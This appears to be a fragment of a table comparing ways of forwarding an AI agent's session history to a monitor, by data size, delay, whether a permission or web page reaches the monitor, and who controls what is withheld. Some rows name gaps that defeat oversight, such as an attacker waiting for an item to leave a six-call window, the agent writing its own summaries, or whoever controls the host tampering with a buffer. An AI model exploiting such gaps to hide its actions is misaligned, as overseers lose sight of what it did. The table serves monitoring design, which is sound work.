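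| Rule | Data sent | Permission from turn 3 arrives? | Web page arrives? | Delay | Who decides what is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history with every call | 167 MB | Yes | Yes | About a second at most | Nobody |
| Each item once, into a side store | 1.65 MB | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Nobody |
| New items and a full copy every 20 calls | 10.8 MB | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Nobody |
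| Last six calls before a risky action | 48 KB | No | No | Almost none | The operator, though an attacker can wait until an item drops out |
| User messages, tool calls and hashes of outputs | 0.2 MB | Yes, unless it refers to a tool output | Only its hash | Almost none | The operator |
| Agent's summary every 20 calls | 80 KB | Perhaps | Perhaps | Up to 20 calls | The agent |
| 1% of sessions, chosen at random | 1.64 MB or nothing | In 1 session out of 100 | In 1 session out of 100 | Almost none | Chance |
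| Local buffer, sent after a trigger | 1.64 MB or nothing | If the trigger fires | If the trigger fires and the buffer is intact | A fraction of a second | The operator's trigger, or anyone who controls the host |
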